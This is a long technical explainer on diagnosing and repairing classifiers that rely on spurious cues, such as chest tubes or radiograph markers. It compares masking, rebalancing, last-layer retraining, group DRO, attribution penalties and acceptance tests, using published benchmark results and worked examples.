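The calculation should also compare retraining with the best alternative. Suppose a filter for the cue selects 1,500 cases a month for human review, including 700 of the 800 conflicting ones. Reviewers are wrong on 10% of the conflicting cases and 5% of the others, and each review costs 10. Review then prevents 210 errors a month, which saves 21,000. The reviews cost 15,000, so the net saving is 6,000 a month. Retraining saves 8,800 a month more than review, so its total net savings exceed those of review after almost seven months.

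### What can change the answer

**Unequal harm.** Errors rarely all cost the same. Suppose the shortcut makes the classifier miss a disease, and each error on a conflicting case costs 500 instead of 100. The monthly saving rises to 110,800 and the payback time falls to about 16 days. If those errors are instead false alarms that cost 30 each, retraining raises the total cost by 2,000 a month, even though it reduces the number of errors. In this example, retraining saves money only if an error on a conflicting case costs more than about 38.

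Jones and colleagues describe a medical example in which the cases where the shortcut conflicts with the correct diagnosis matter most. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to use the tube as a sign of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed or treated.

The errors may be concentrated in one group. Suppose 600 of the 800 conflicting cases come from a group of 1,000 patients. That group's error rate is 26%, compared with 5.8% for everyone else. Retraining lowers the group's rate to 8.4% and raises everyone else's to 6.1%. Retraining still prevents 148 errors a month overall, so the payback time doesn't change, but few people would consider a 26% error rate for one group acceptable. A team can set a maximum error rate for every group and act when a group exceeds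 it, even if retraining doesn't pay for itself.

**New sites.** If 3% of current cases are conflicting, retraining would add about seven errors a month. But if a planned expansion will raise the share to 20%, retraining will break even within about five weeks of the expansion. If preparing the new model takes three months, the team should start at least three months before the expansion. Work by Compton and colleagues suggests caution about simply adding the new sites' data to the old, because if the disease is more common at some sites than at others, the model can learn to use the site itself as a cue.

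**Uncertain estimates.** If the team measures the error rates of 40% and 10% on separate samples of 100 conflicting cases each, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 19 to 41 percentage points. With the other figures fixed, the payback time could range from 2.5 to 10 months.

The effect on ordinary cases matters as much because there are so many of them. If their error rate rose by three percentage points instead of one, retraining would add 36 errors a month overall. Reliably distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 6% one would take about 8,000 labelled cases per model if each model were tested on a separate sample. Running both models on the same cases usually reduces this number. Sadeghian and colleagues make their final comparison this way, using only the cases where exactly one of the two models is right.

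Retraining may also fail to remove the shortcut. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule for ageing models, which is to retrain when the probability that the data has really changed exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of failing to retrain when needed. For a shortcut, the relevant probability is that retraining will work. In the example, success would save 177,600 over a year. If failure left the errors unchanged, spending 60,000 would be worthwhile only if the probability of success were above 34%. A pilot is a cheap way to estimate that probability.

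### Decision table

More than one row may apply, because a team often needs a temporary measure while it prepares a permanent one.

| Situation | Choice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting cases are rare, errors on them do little harm and no group has an unacceptable error rate | Keep the model and document the limit | Whether the share of conflicting cases rises |
| The correlation fails only at known sites, on known devices or in known groups | Restrict the model's use | Whether practice changes at the approved sites |
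| The team can detect the cue and reviewers have time | Send cases to people, selected by the cue | Reviewers' own error rate, especially missed cases |
| The team has no suitable new data, or errors need to fall before retraining can finish | Correct the existing model | Errors on both conflicting and ordinary cases |
| New data or a new objective breaks the correlation, and the model will stay in use beyond the payback time | Retrain | A pilot's errors on labelled conflicting cases |
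| A group's error rate is above the agreed maximum | Restrict or send cases to people now, and correct or retrain even if it doesn't pay for itself | Error rates for every group after the change |
| An expansion will make conflicting cases common | Retrain before the expansion | Whether the combined data links site and label |
| The team has too few labelled conflicting cases to estimate the benefit | Label more cases before deciding, and restrict use meanwhile if errors could do serious harm | Whether the interval for the payback time is narrow enough to decide |
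| Errors do serious harm and no temporary measure controls them | Withdraw the model | The error rate of whatever replaces it |

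## Repairing the classifier

Repairs for a confirmed shortcut range from covering the cue in each input to training the whole network with a new objective. Some require the team to know only that some group of cases fails, others which inputs contain the cue, and others exactly where the cue lies in each input.

### Masking the cue

Masking replaces the cue with a neutral value in every input, without changing the model. In tabular data, the team sets the suspected column to a constant. In text, it replaces a cue such as a brand name with a placeholder, and in an image it covers the region that contains the cue.

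Masking usually also requires moving the classification threshold. In the invented radiograph example, with every marker hidden, films with an opacity get a score of −0.5 and films without an opacity get −2. Both scores are below the threshold of 0, so the classifier would miss every patient with the disease. Moving the threshold to −1.25 makes every prediction correct. A team with a real classifier would choose the new threshold using labelled, masked cases.

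Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured the effect of masking on bird classifiers. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each one on ordinary images and on images with a plain grey background:

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
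|---|---|---|
| 95% of birds on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All birds on their usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognised birds well once the background was removed. In the last row, the network trained on masked images did no better on ordinary images than one trained with the spurious correlation, so teams that mask the training images have to mask production inputs too.

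Masking a cue requires finding it in every new input. If a detector misses one marker in ten, the shortcut stays active in the films with the missed markers. The masked area can also act as a cue. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of images with a 0 or a 1 in the top half. Blacking out that half may lead a network to classify the image as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Masking also can't remove a property of the whole image, such as sharpness.

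### Changing the training data

The other repair that keeps the architecture and training objective is to change the data and retrain the whole model. One can also retrain only the last layer on the changed data, which takes much less compute.

Collecting conflicting cases is the most direct approach. Le and colleagues measured how many it takes by varying the share of birds on the wrong background while keeping the size of the training set fixed:

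| Birds of each class on the wrong background | Waterbirds on land, correct | Waterbirds on water, correct | Landbirds on water, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 94% | 34% |
| 5% | 46% | 91% | 78% |
| 25% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 84% | 83% | 98% |

Raising the share from 5% to 25% improved accuracy on waterbirds on land by 28 points and lowered it on waterbirds on water by one point. Raising it further to 50% added another 10 points on land but lowered accuracy on water by another 7. A team may therefore get most of the benefit well before the cue and the label are fully independent.

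If 5% of films are conflicting, finding 500 of them by random sampling means labelling about 10,000 films. Searching by the cue requires less labelling. For example, one can label only films without a marker until enough of them show disease. Films from a new hospital may supply many conflicting cases, but they can also introduce a new spurious correlation, as Compton and colleagues found.

Rebalancing uses the data the team already has. Each training case needs a label for the cue as well as the class, so that the team can sort the cases into groups. The team can discard cases until all groups are the same size, or keep them all and give small groups more weight. In the radiograph data, each conflicting case would get a weight of 10 and each ordinary case a weight of 0.53. The marker would then agree with disease in half of the weighted data.

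Discarding cases to make the groups equal in size can be effective even when few cases remain. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so four equal groups leave only 224 of the 4,795. In results that Kirichenko and colleagues compiled, discarding cases raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 89.1% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 85.6% on the CelebA photographs of faces, but only from 65.9% to 68.9% on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. Weighting wastes less data, but a large network can memorise a few heavily weighted cases. Neither method works if a group is empty, as with the skin-lesion images in which no malignant lesion had a coloured patch.

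Edited copies of other images can fill an empty group. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) studied a classifier that detected 86.6% of tennis rackets when a person was in the picture and 41.2% when nobody was. Its method, SPIRE, sorts images into four groups by whether they contain the object and whether they contain the cue, which here is a person. It then edits copies of images from the large groups so that they belong in the small ones.

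Suppose the object and the cue each appear in half the images, and a share p of the images with the cue also contain the object. If p is above 0.5, SPIRE makes each type of edit with probability

(2p − 1) / (2p)

With 200 images and p = 0.9, the two large groups (pictures with both a person and a racket, and pictures with neither) have 90 images each, and the two small groups have 10 each. Each edit has a probability of 0.44, so removing people from the pictures with both gives about 40 copies. Removing rackets from those pictures also gives about 40, as does adding people or adding rackets to the pictures with neither. Each small group therefore gains about 80 copies, which brings all four groups to about 90 images. Half of the pictures with a grey box in place of a removed object contain a racket, so the box doesn't predict the label.

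A radiographer can add or remove a marker but can't add a disease. When only the cue can be added or removed like this, SPIRE adds it to every image without it and covers it with a grey box in every image with it. The cue then no longer predicts the label, but the grey boxes do, because they appear mostly in the class that used to have the cue. Covering random areas in both classes would weaken this new correlation.

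Plumb and colleagues met this problem when they trained a network to distinguish runways from streets. Removing the aeroplanes changed 50.7% of its predictions for runways. SPIRE raised average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, from 48.9 to 83.2 on data in which aeroplanes were equally common in both classes, but lowered it from 95.0 to 92.8 on the original data. All the test images were unedited, so recognising boxes could not have improved the score. When they corrected 29 patterns at once in a classifier for everyday objects, the score rose only from 46.2 to 47.3. SPIRE also needs an outline of every object it edits, although rough outlines from an automatic method gave useful results on skin lesions.

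### Removing the cue's direction from the representation

Inside a network, each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations. A cue often corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers, and a team can remove that direction without training the network again. The version in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* first trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of inputs with the cue from those without it. The classifier's weights give the direction v, scaled to length 1. A new step in the network then replaces the activations a with

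a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz)

The middle term removes the component of a along v, and the last term adds back a fixed amount taken from a reference point z. The team needs examples with and without the cue but doesn't need to know where the cue is in the image.

For the radiograph classifier, a is the pair (opacity, marker) and v is (0, 1). *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* sets z to the average of the inputs without the cue. This changes the marker to 0 in every film, so the score never exceeds −0.5 and the classifier misses all disease, as it did with masking. If z is instead the average of all training films, the marker becomes 0.5 and the score becomes −0.5 + 1.5 × opacity, which classifies every film correctly.

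Removing a badly estimated direction can do more damage than the shortcut. Suppose the team estimates v as the difference between the average film with a marker and the average film without one. Because the marker usually accompanies disease, that difference is 0.9 for the opacity and 1 for the marker. Removing v changes the classifier's weights from 1.5 and 3 to −0.66 and 0.60, so an opacity would count against disease. Comparing films with and without the marker within one class avoids the problem, because only the marker then differs.

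The evidence that projection works on real images is weak. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* tested it on a skin-lesion network that associated coloured band-aids with harmless moles. Adding the band-aid direction to the activations of a late layer reduced the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11, and projection restored it to 0.96. But projection was almost certain to succeed, because the test added the same direction that projection removes.

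Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, ran a harder test by pasting real band-aids into other skin images. Projection raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.9 to 2.1 points in three networks. It didn't help in networks that had learned to use an inserted line of text. The likely reason, given in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, is that projection never changes the weights, so the network can't learn to use other features instead. Projection works for the radiograph classifier only because that classifier already gives the opacity some weight.

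An alternative is to let the later layers adapt by adding the cue's direction to activations during a short period of further training, so that the direction stops predicting the label. In the text experiment, this raised one network's F1 score from 38.8 to 72.4. But the share of the attribution that fell on the text also rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%, so a team that judged the repair by heatmaps alone would have rejected it.

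### Muting features with a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to both the cue and a relevant feature, so switching it off removes both. When Le and colleagues switched off the last-layer neurons whose heatmaps fell mainly on the patch in skin-lesion images, worst-group accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, try to separate the features first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the original activations from them. The repair has four steps:

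1. Train the autoencoder on the activations that enter the classifier's last layer. Its loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the total activity of the features.
2. Label a small set of images for the presence of the cue, and calculate how strongly each feature correlates with it.
3. Set the most strongly correlated features to zero. Ahsan and colleagues mute 1% of them.
4. Reconstruct the activations and pass them to the original last layer.

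In a test of the method on skin lesions, coloured patches appeared with half the benign images and 0.5% of the malignant ones. Using 25 labelled images from each of the four groups (benign and malignant, with and without patches), the method raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet50, a common image network, from 33.5% to 74.9%. Using only the 50 benign images, it raised accuracy to 74.3%. This helps teams that have no conflicting cases of one class, such as malignant lesions with patches, because they can find the features that respond to a patch by comparing benign images with and without one.

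Muting fails when the same features carry both the shortcut and the real signal. On Waterbirds, AlexNet, an older network, improved only from 20.2% to 41.2%. An experiment by Le and colleagues suggests why this can happen. They pruned the parts of a skin-lesion network that handled the patch, and its accuracy on malignant lesions became nearly the same with and without a patch. But accuracy on those without a patch dropped from 57% to about 49%, so the pruned parts had also held information about the disease.

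### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues drew a hopeful conclusion from their grey backgrounds. If a network can recognise birds once the background is gone, it has learned the relevant features and merely gives them too little weight. Their repair, deep feature reweighting, changes only those weights:

1. Keep the trained network up to its last layer, and discard that layer.
2. Assemble a small set of labelled cases in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. These should preferably be cases the network didn't train on.
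3. Train a new last layer on this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

They repeat the third step on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by the original group sizes, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Once the activations are stored, training takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for more than a million images.

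The balanced set must be large enough. Ahsan and colleagues compared last-layer retraining with muting for different numbers of labelled images per group. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Data and network | Unrepaired | Muting, 25 per group | Last layer, 25 per group | Muting, 200 per group | Last layer, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
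| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |

With 25 labeled images per group, last-layer retraining made the ResNet50 worse on skin lesions. Only 100 images were available for selecting among about 2,000 features. Muting did better on both ResNet50 networks when labels were few, but its advantage had almost disappeared at 200 images per group. For AlexNet on birds, last-layer retraining was better at every number of labels tried. Each test group had only 100 images, so the accuracies could be off by up to about ten points.

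Last-layer retraining also leaves the cue in the network. Le and colleagues scored each neuron by how much of its heatmap fell on the cue. On skin lesions, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, but the neurons it kept had an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.40 before retraining. Their earlier paper, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), also found that the repaired model retains information about the cue. The shortcut can come back if someone later retrains the last layer on ordinary data.

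### Cues inherited from a pretrained encoder

Many teams train only a small classifier on the outputs of an encoder, a network that someone else has already trained on a large dataset. The encoder may represent a cue strongly and the relevant feature poorly, and retraining the classifier can't restore information that the encoder has discarded.

Suppose an encoder reduces each radiograph to a single number, opacity + 2 × marker. A film with neither feature gets 0, an opacity alone gets 1, a marker alone gets 2, and both together get 3. Disease is present at 1 and 3 but not at 0 and 2, so no threshold separates the classes. On perfectly balanced data, the best last layer is right 75% of the time because it always misclassifies one of the four kinds of film. If the encoder had a second output for the opacity alone, a last layer trained on the same balanced data would classify every film correctly.

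Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer of one such network left most of this preference in place. On images in which texture and shape conflict, the original network followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without the original textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained on those images from the beginning reached 81.4%. However, training from the beginning also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to 60.3%, compared with 65.1% for last-layer retraining and 76.0% for the original network.

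A team can check an encoder before building on it by training a linear classifier on its outputs with balanced data, then testing that classifier on held-out conflicting cases. If accuracy is good, retraining the last layer should be enough. In tests with stacked pictures, Kirichenko and colleagues could nearly always recover the relevant feature this way, even from networks that got every conflicting case wrong. The exception was a network trained to recognise cars and trucks in pictures where a digit, a much simpler feature, predicted the label perfectly. If the relevant feature can't be recovered, the team has to train the encoder as well or choose another one. Further training on the old data won't help, because the cue still predicts the label there.

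### Training the whole network for its worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which conflicting cases barely affect when they are rare. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g for the average loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it after each step in proportion to the exponential of that group's loss, so training concentrates on groups with high loss.

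The radiograph classifier has the same average error as one that misses the faintest tenth of opacities, but its worst-group error rate is 100%, compared with 10% for the other. Group DRO would therefore strongly favor the other classifier.

The table gives worst-group accuracies compiled by Kirichenko and colleagues. CivilComments consists of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims as the cue. "Just Train Twice" is a method for teams without cue labels for their training data. It trains one network to find cases that are probably conflicting, then gives them more weight when training a second:

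| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer only | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Group DRO clearly outperforms last-layer retraining only on MultiNLI, and it takes far more compute because the team may have to train the network several times to find good settings. It also needs cue labels for the whole training set, or a substitute such as groups inferred from heatmaps.

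The main weakness of group DRO is memorisation. A large network can bring the training loss close to zero in every group, which leaves almost no worst-group loss to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the objective with stronger regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit individual cases. Just Train Twice also gives extra weight to wrongly labelled and unusually hard cases, because it can't distinguish them from cases that conflict with the shortcut.

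### Penalising attributions to the cue

Attributions can also become part of the training objective. In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed a method known as "Right for the Right Reasons" (RRR), which penalises a network for being sensitive to regions that someone has marked as irrelevant. Pahde and colleagues write the loss as

loss = L + λ × ‖M ∘ ∇ₓL‖²

L is the cross-entropy loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The mask M is 1 on the cue and 0 elsewhere, ∘ multiplies the mask and the gradient pixel by pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the radiograph classifier, the gradient for the marker is proportional to the marker's weight, so the penalty pushes that weight from 3 towards 0.

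Pahde and colleagues compared a slightly modified version with the repairs that use the cue's direction. They tested three image networks on skin lesions after inserting the cue into the test images. The table gives F1 scores:

| Cue and network | Uncorrected | Projection | Direction added in training | Attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid, VGG-16 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Band-aid, ResNet-18 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
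| Band-aid, EfficientNet-B0 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Text, VGG-16 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 12.5 | 39.2 |
| Text, ResNet-18 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 52.9 | 70.4 |
| Text, EfficientNet-B0 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 72.4 | 65.8 |

The penalty gave the best score in five of the six rows and lowered F1 on the original images by at most three points. Pahde and colleagues trained only the last dense layers, and they think this was too little to correct the VGG-16 network that used the text. Applying the penalty while training the whole network might work better, but they didn't test this.

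A low penalty doesn't prove that the network ignores the cue. Gradients miss features where the output is flat, so a network could use the marker while the penalty stays low. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* cites a related result that someone can alter a model's attribution maps almost arbitrarily without changing its predictions. The penalty also can't stop a network from treating a cue's absence as evidence, because there is nothing in the image to mark. In controlled tests by Plumb and colleagues, neither RRR nor a related penalty helped when the cue's presence was evidence against the class, as when a classifier had learned that a picture with a cat contains no tie.

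### Reveal to Revise

Drawing a mask around every cue by hand would make attribution penalties impractical for large datasets. Pahde and colleagues automate this step in Reveal to Revise, a cycle that connects the search for shortcuts to their repair:

1. **Reveal:** cluster heatmaps with SpRAy, or inspect the images and regions that most strongly activate individual parts of the network.
2. **Locate:** label images that contain the cue, find its direction in the activations, and run layer-wise relevance propagation backwards from that direction. The resulting heatmap shows where the cue is, and a threshold turns it into a mask.
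3. **Revise:** correct the model, for example with an attribution penalty.
4. **Evaluate:** paste the located cues into other test images, and measure both accuracy and the share of attribution that falls on the cue.

The two search methods complement each other. In radiographs of children's hands, a network estimated age partly from the lead letter "L" that marks the left side. The images were scaled to show hands at a similar size, so the letter looked larger beside a small child's hand. Inspecting parts of the network revealed this cue, but SpRAy found no cluster for it.

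Pahde and colleagues ran the cycle three times on one skin-lesion network, penalising skin markings, then band-aids, then rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network wouldn't relearn the old shortcuts. The share of attribution on rulers fell from 24.2% to 8.5%, and on band-aids from 45.5% to 15.7%. F1 on images with the cue inserted improved much less, from 60.5 to 64.0 for rulers and from 59.7 to 63.4 for band-aids, while F1 on the original images hardly changed. The pasted cues may have covered parts of some lesions, which would limit how far the scores could recover. Even so, the fall in attribution makes the repair look more successful than the predictions do.

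The labels in the second step matter most, since a direction based on a few badly chosen images leads to bad masks and a bad correction. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the cycle to improve these labels. The extended cycle trains a first direction on the images already known to contain the cue, then uses that direction to score the images labelled as clean. High scores point to cases the first search missed. The cycle then updates the labels and the direction before locating the cue in the images.

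### Choosing a repair

No repair comes out ahead in all of these comparisons. The ranking changes with the network, the cue and the number of labels, so a team is better off trying two inexpensive repairs on its own conflicting cases than adopting the winner of a published benchmark. The choice depends mainly on how much the team knows about the cue:

| What the team knows | Repairs to consider | What they require |
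|---|---|---|
| The cue is confirmed, and the team can outline it | Masking, edited copies or an attribution penalty | Outlines, by hand or automatic |
| The cue is confirmed but has no outline, as with sharpness or scanner type | Rebalancing, last-layer retraining or group DRO | Cue labels, and conflicting cases of every class |
| The cue is confirmed, but one class has no conflicting cases | Edited copies, or muting based on the other class | A realistic way to edit the cue, or labelled cases with and without it in one class |
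| The cue is only suspected | An insertion test, then last-layer retraining or muting as a trial | Up to about 200 labelled cases per group |
| Errors suggest a shortcut, but nobody has located the cue | New data from the places where the model fails, Just Train Twice or groups inferred from heatmaps | Labelled test cases from those places |

Last-layer retraining and muting suit a suspected cue because they take little work and are easy to undo. If the trial shows no benefit, the team can restore a saved copy of the old last layer or bypass the autoencoder.

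A shortcut is hardest to repair when nobody has identified the cue, because masks, edits and directions all require a description of it. Training on new data from the sites where errors are common can still help if the cue is less predictive there. The team also has to test the repaired model on cases from those sites, since it may have started relying on a different cue.

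## Checking the new model and changing how the next one is built

A repaired model has to pass tests on the cases the repair should help and on those it might harm. The team should choose the test data, measurements and thresholds before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to relax a threshold that a promising model narrowly misses. Trying many candidates on one test set also makes it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by luck. If five inadequate models each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%.

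### Acceptance checks

The thresholds in this table are invented, for a radiograph classifier that had used a marker as a sign of disease:

| Check | Test data | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 200 films without a marker that the model classifies as negative | At most 12 turn positive when the team adds a marker |
| Average change in score | The same films | The change is less than a tenth of the old model's |
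| Worst-group accuracy | 500 labelled films for each combination of disease and marker | No group has more than 61 errors |
| Accuracy on a new source | 1,000 labelled films from a hospital that supplied no data for training or repair | The new model makes fewer errors than the old one |
| Cases the old model got right | 2,000 of them, chosen at random | At most 100 are now wrong |

With 12 flips in 200, we can be 95% confident that the true flip rate is below 10%, the threshold below which Adebayo and colleagues treat a model as not relying on a cue. With 61 errors in 500, we can be 95% confident that a group's true error rate is below 15%. If each group had only 200 films, the test could allow at most 21 errors, and a model with a true error rate of 10% would fail about a third of the time. With 500 films, it would fail about one time in twenty.

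The second check is needed because a model can rely on a cue that rarely flips a prediction by itself. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) planted eight cues that each predicted the label in photographs of cats and dogs. Changing one cue rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on flips found no shortcut in three of five training runs, while a test based on the change in score found all eight cues.

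Testing on films from a new hospital helps catch shortcuts nobody has identified. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that testing for known shortcuts confirms only that a model avoids those shortcuts, not that it uses relevant features. The old and new models should classify the same films from the new hospital, so that differences in how hard patients are to diagnose don't affect the comparison.

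The last check can reveal new errors that the totals don't show. In the payback example, retraining reduced the errors in 10,000 cases from 780 to 632. The new model may have corrected 550 old errors and made 402 new ones, or 4.4% of the cases the old model got right. Users who have learned when to trust the old model will not expect those new errors. The team should read a sample of them and check whether they are concentrated in one group.

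### Why clean heatmaps can't certify the repair

A model trained with an attribution penalty can have clean heatmaps and still use the marker. Suppose the radiograph classifier measures the marker's brightness from 0 to 1. The marker adds nothing to the score when its brightness is below 0.4, 3 points when it is above 0.6, and a linearly increasing amount in between. In every real film the marker's brightness is 0 or 1, where the function is flat, so the gradient is zero, the heatmap is blank at the marker, and a gradient penalty has nothing to correct. But adding a marker to a healthy patient's film raises the score from −2 to 1 and causes a false positive.

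A second attribution method is worth running, since integrated gradients with an all-absent baseline would reveal the shortcut in this classifier. A clean result from the second method is still weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary model, because a penalty on one kind of attribution may reduce others without removing the shortcut. In the earlier example with invented rates, a clean review halved the odds of a shortcut. If the penalty produces clean heatmaps in 95% of models that still use the cue and in all models that don't, a clean heatmap barely lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.95.

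The insertion test can have the same problem, because a model trained on films with pasted markers may learn to ignore pasted markers while still responding to real ones. The test should therefore use markers from films that were not used in the repair, and the worst-group check should use real conflicting cases where they exist. Attributions are still useful for finding new suspected shortcuts among the new model's errors.

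### When another shortcut gets stronger

After a repair, a model may rely more on another cue that still predicts the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to measure this (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023). Each image shows an urban car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a truck. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's class in 95% of training images. The test images are balanced.

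The table gives accuracy on test images where one or both cues conflict with the car, calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report:

| Training | Cue labels used | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Discarding cases until groups are equal | background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Discarding cases until groups are equal | object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
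| Group DRO | background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Last layer only | background | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Last layer only | object | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Group DRO | both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Every repair that used labels for one cue made the other shortcut stronger. Balancing by object was the worst case, lowering accuracy on images with a conflicting background from 82.3% to 32.9%. Accuracy on images where both cues conflict rose slightly, so a team that tracked only this hardest group would have recorded an improvement. Li and colleagues therefore measure a separate gap for each cue.

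Methods that look for conflicting cases automatically had the same problem. When the first network in Just Train Twice trained for one pass through the data, the method weakened the background shortcut and strengthened the object shortcut. After two passes it did the opposite, because networks learn the background first and the object later.

Li and colleagues also report the effect on ImageNet, but the evidence is weaker. Many of ImageNet's cardboard-box images carry a watermark, and networks learned to associate it with boxes. Training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on accuracy for boxes from 30 to 36 percentage points, but the class has only 50 test images, so the increase amounts to three images.

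Alavi offers an explanation based on a linear model, which adds up the contributions of the cues. Suppose the relevant evidence adds 2 points for the right class, the marker adds 2 and the patient's shoulder position adds 3, and each cue subtracts the same amount when it conflicts. If only the position conflicts, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the prediction is right. Once a repair removes the marker's influence, the total is −1 and the prediction is wrong. If both cues conflict, the repair raises the total from −3 to −1, but the prediction is still wrong. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it causes errors in any group that depended on that cue to outweigh another.

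In bird photographs with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark, removing one shortcut lowered accuracy on images where only the other conflicted with the label. Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on watermark conflicts after the background shortcut was removed, and from 91.9% to 86.2% on background conflicts after the watermark shortcut was removed. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background shortcut removed, 85.8% with the watermark shortcut removed, and 98.2% with both removed. The preprint discloses that AI tools drafted its proofs and helped design its experiments, so the theory deserves independent checking, but these results agree with those of Li and colleagues.

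A team should therefore repair all known shortcuts together where it can. Li and colleagues did this with a separate last layer for each type of edit and another classifier to weight the layers' outputs. Accuracy was at least 90% in all three columns of the table, but the method requires someone to name each type of cue and find a way to edit it.

### When removing a feature lowers accuracy

A repair can also reduce accuracy without strengthening another shortcut. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that this can happen even when the spurious feature adds no information beyond what the relevant features provide.

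A small version of their argument has two relevant features, a and b, and a target of 2a + 2b. The spurious feature is s = a + kb. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s is 1 and the target is 2. Training chooses the smallest weights that fit this example. Without s, it gives a weight of 2 to a and 0 to b. With s, it gives a weight of 1 to each of a and s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Since s contains k units of b, the second model in effect gives b a weight of k. If k is 2, this model matches the target exactly, and removing s makes it worse. If k is −2, removing s helps. The result depends on how the features vary in the group that receives the predictions, so removal may not help even if the cue and the label are independent in the dataset.

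In a test on photographs from CelebA, Khani and Liang trained a small network to recognise lipstick, with earrings as the spurious cue. They supplied the cue as a separate input, then removed it:

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
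| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

The worst group gained 26 points and the best group lost 11. The photographs still showed the earrings, so the second network may have used them too. That network also had only 1,000 labelled images. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew.

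The last column is for a remedy that uses the old model as a teacher. The old model labels 50,000 unlabelled images, with the cue available to it. The new model then trains on both these labels and the original ones, but without access to the cue. This recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all the gain for the worst group. A team that tries it should check that the old model's shortcut errors haven't become training labels.

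In a toxicity classifier, replacing identity terms with a placeholder raised accuracy by 19 points on harmless comments containing the word "gay" and lowered it by 40 points on toxic comments containing the word. Self-training gave little improvement overall. One reason was that some comments are toxic only when they refer to a particular group, so the identity term was partly relevant.

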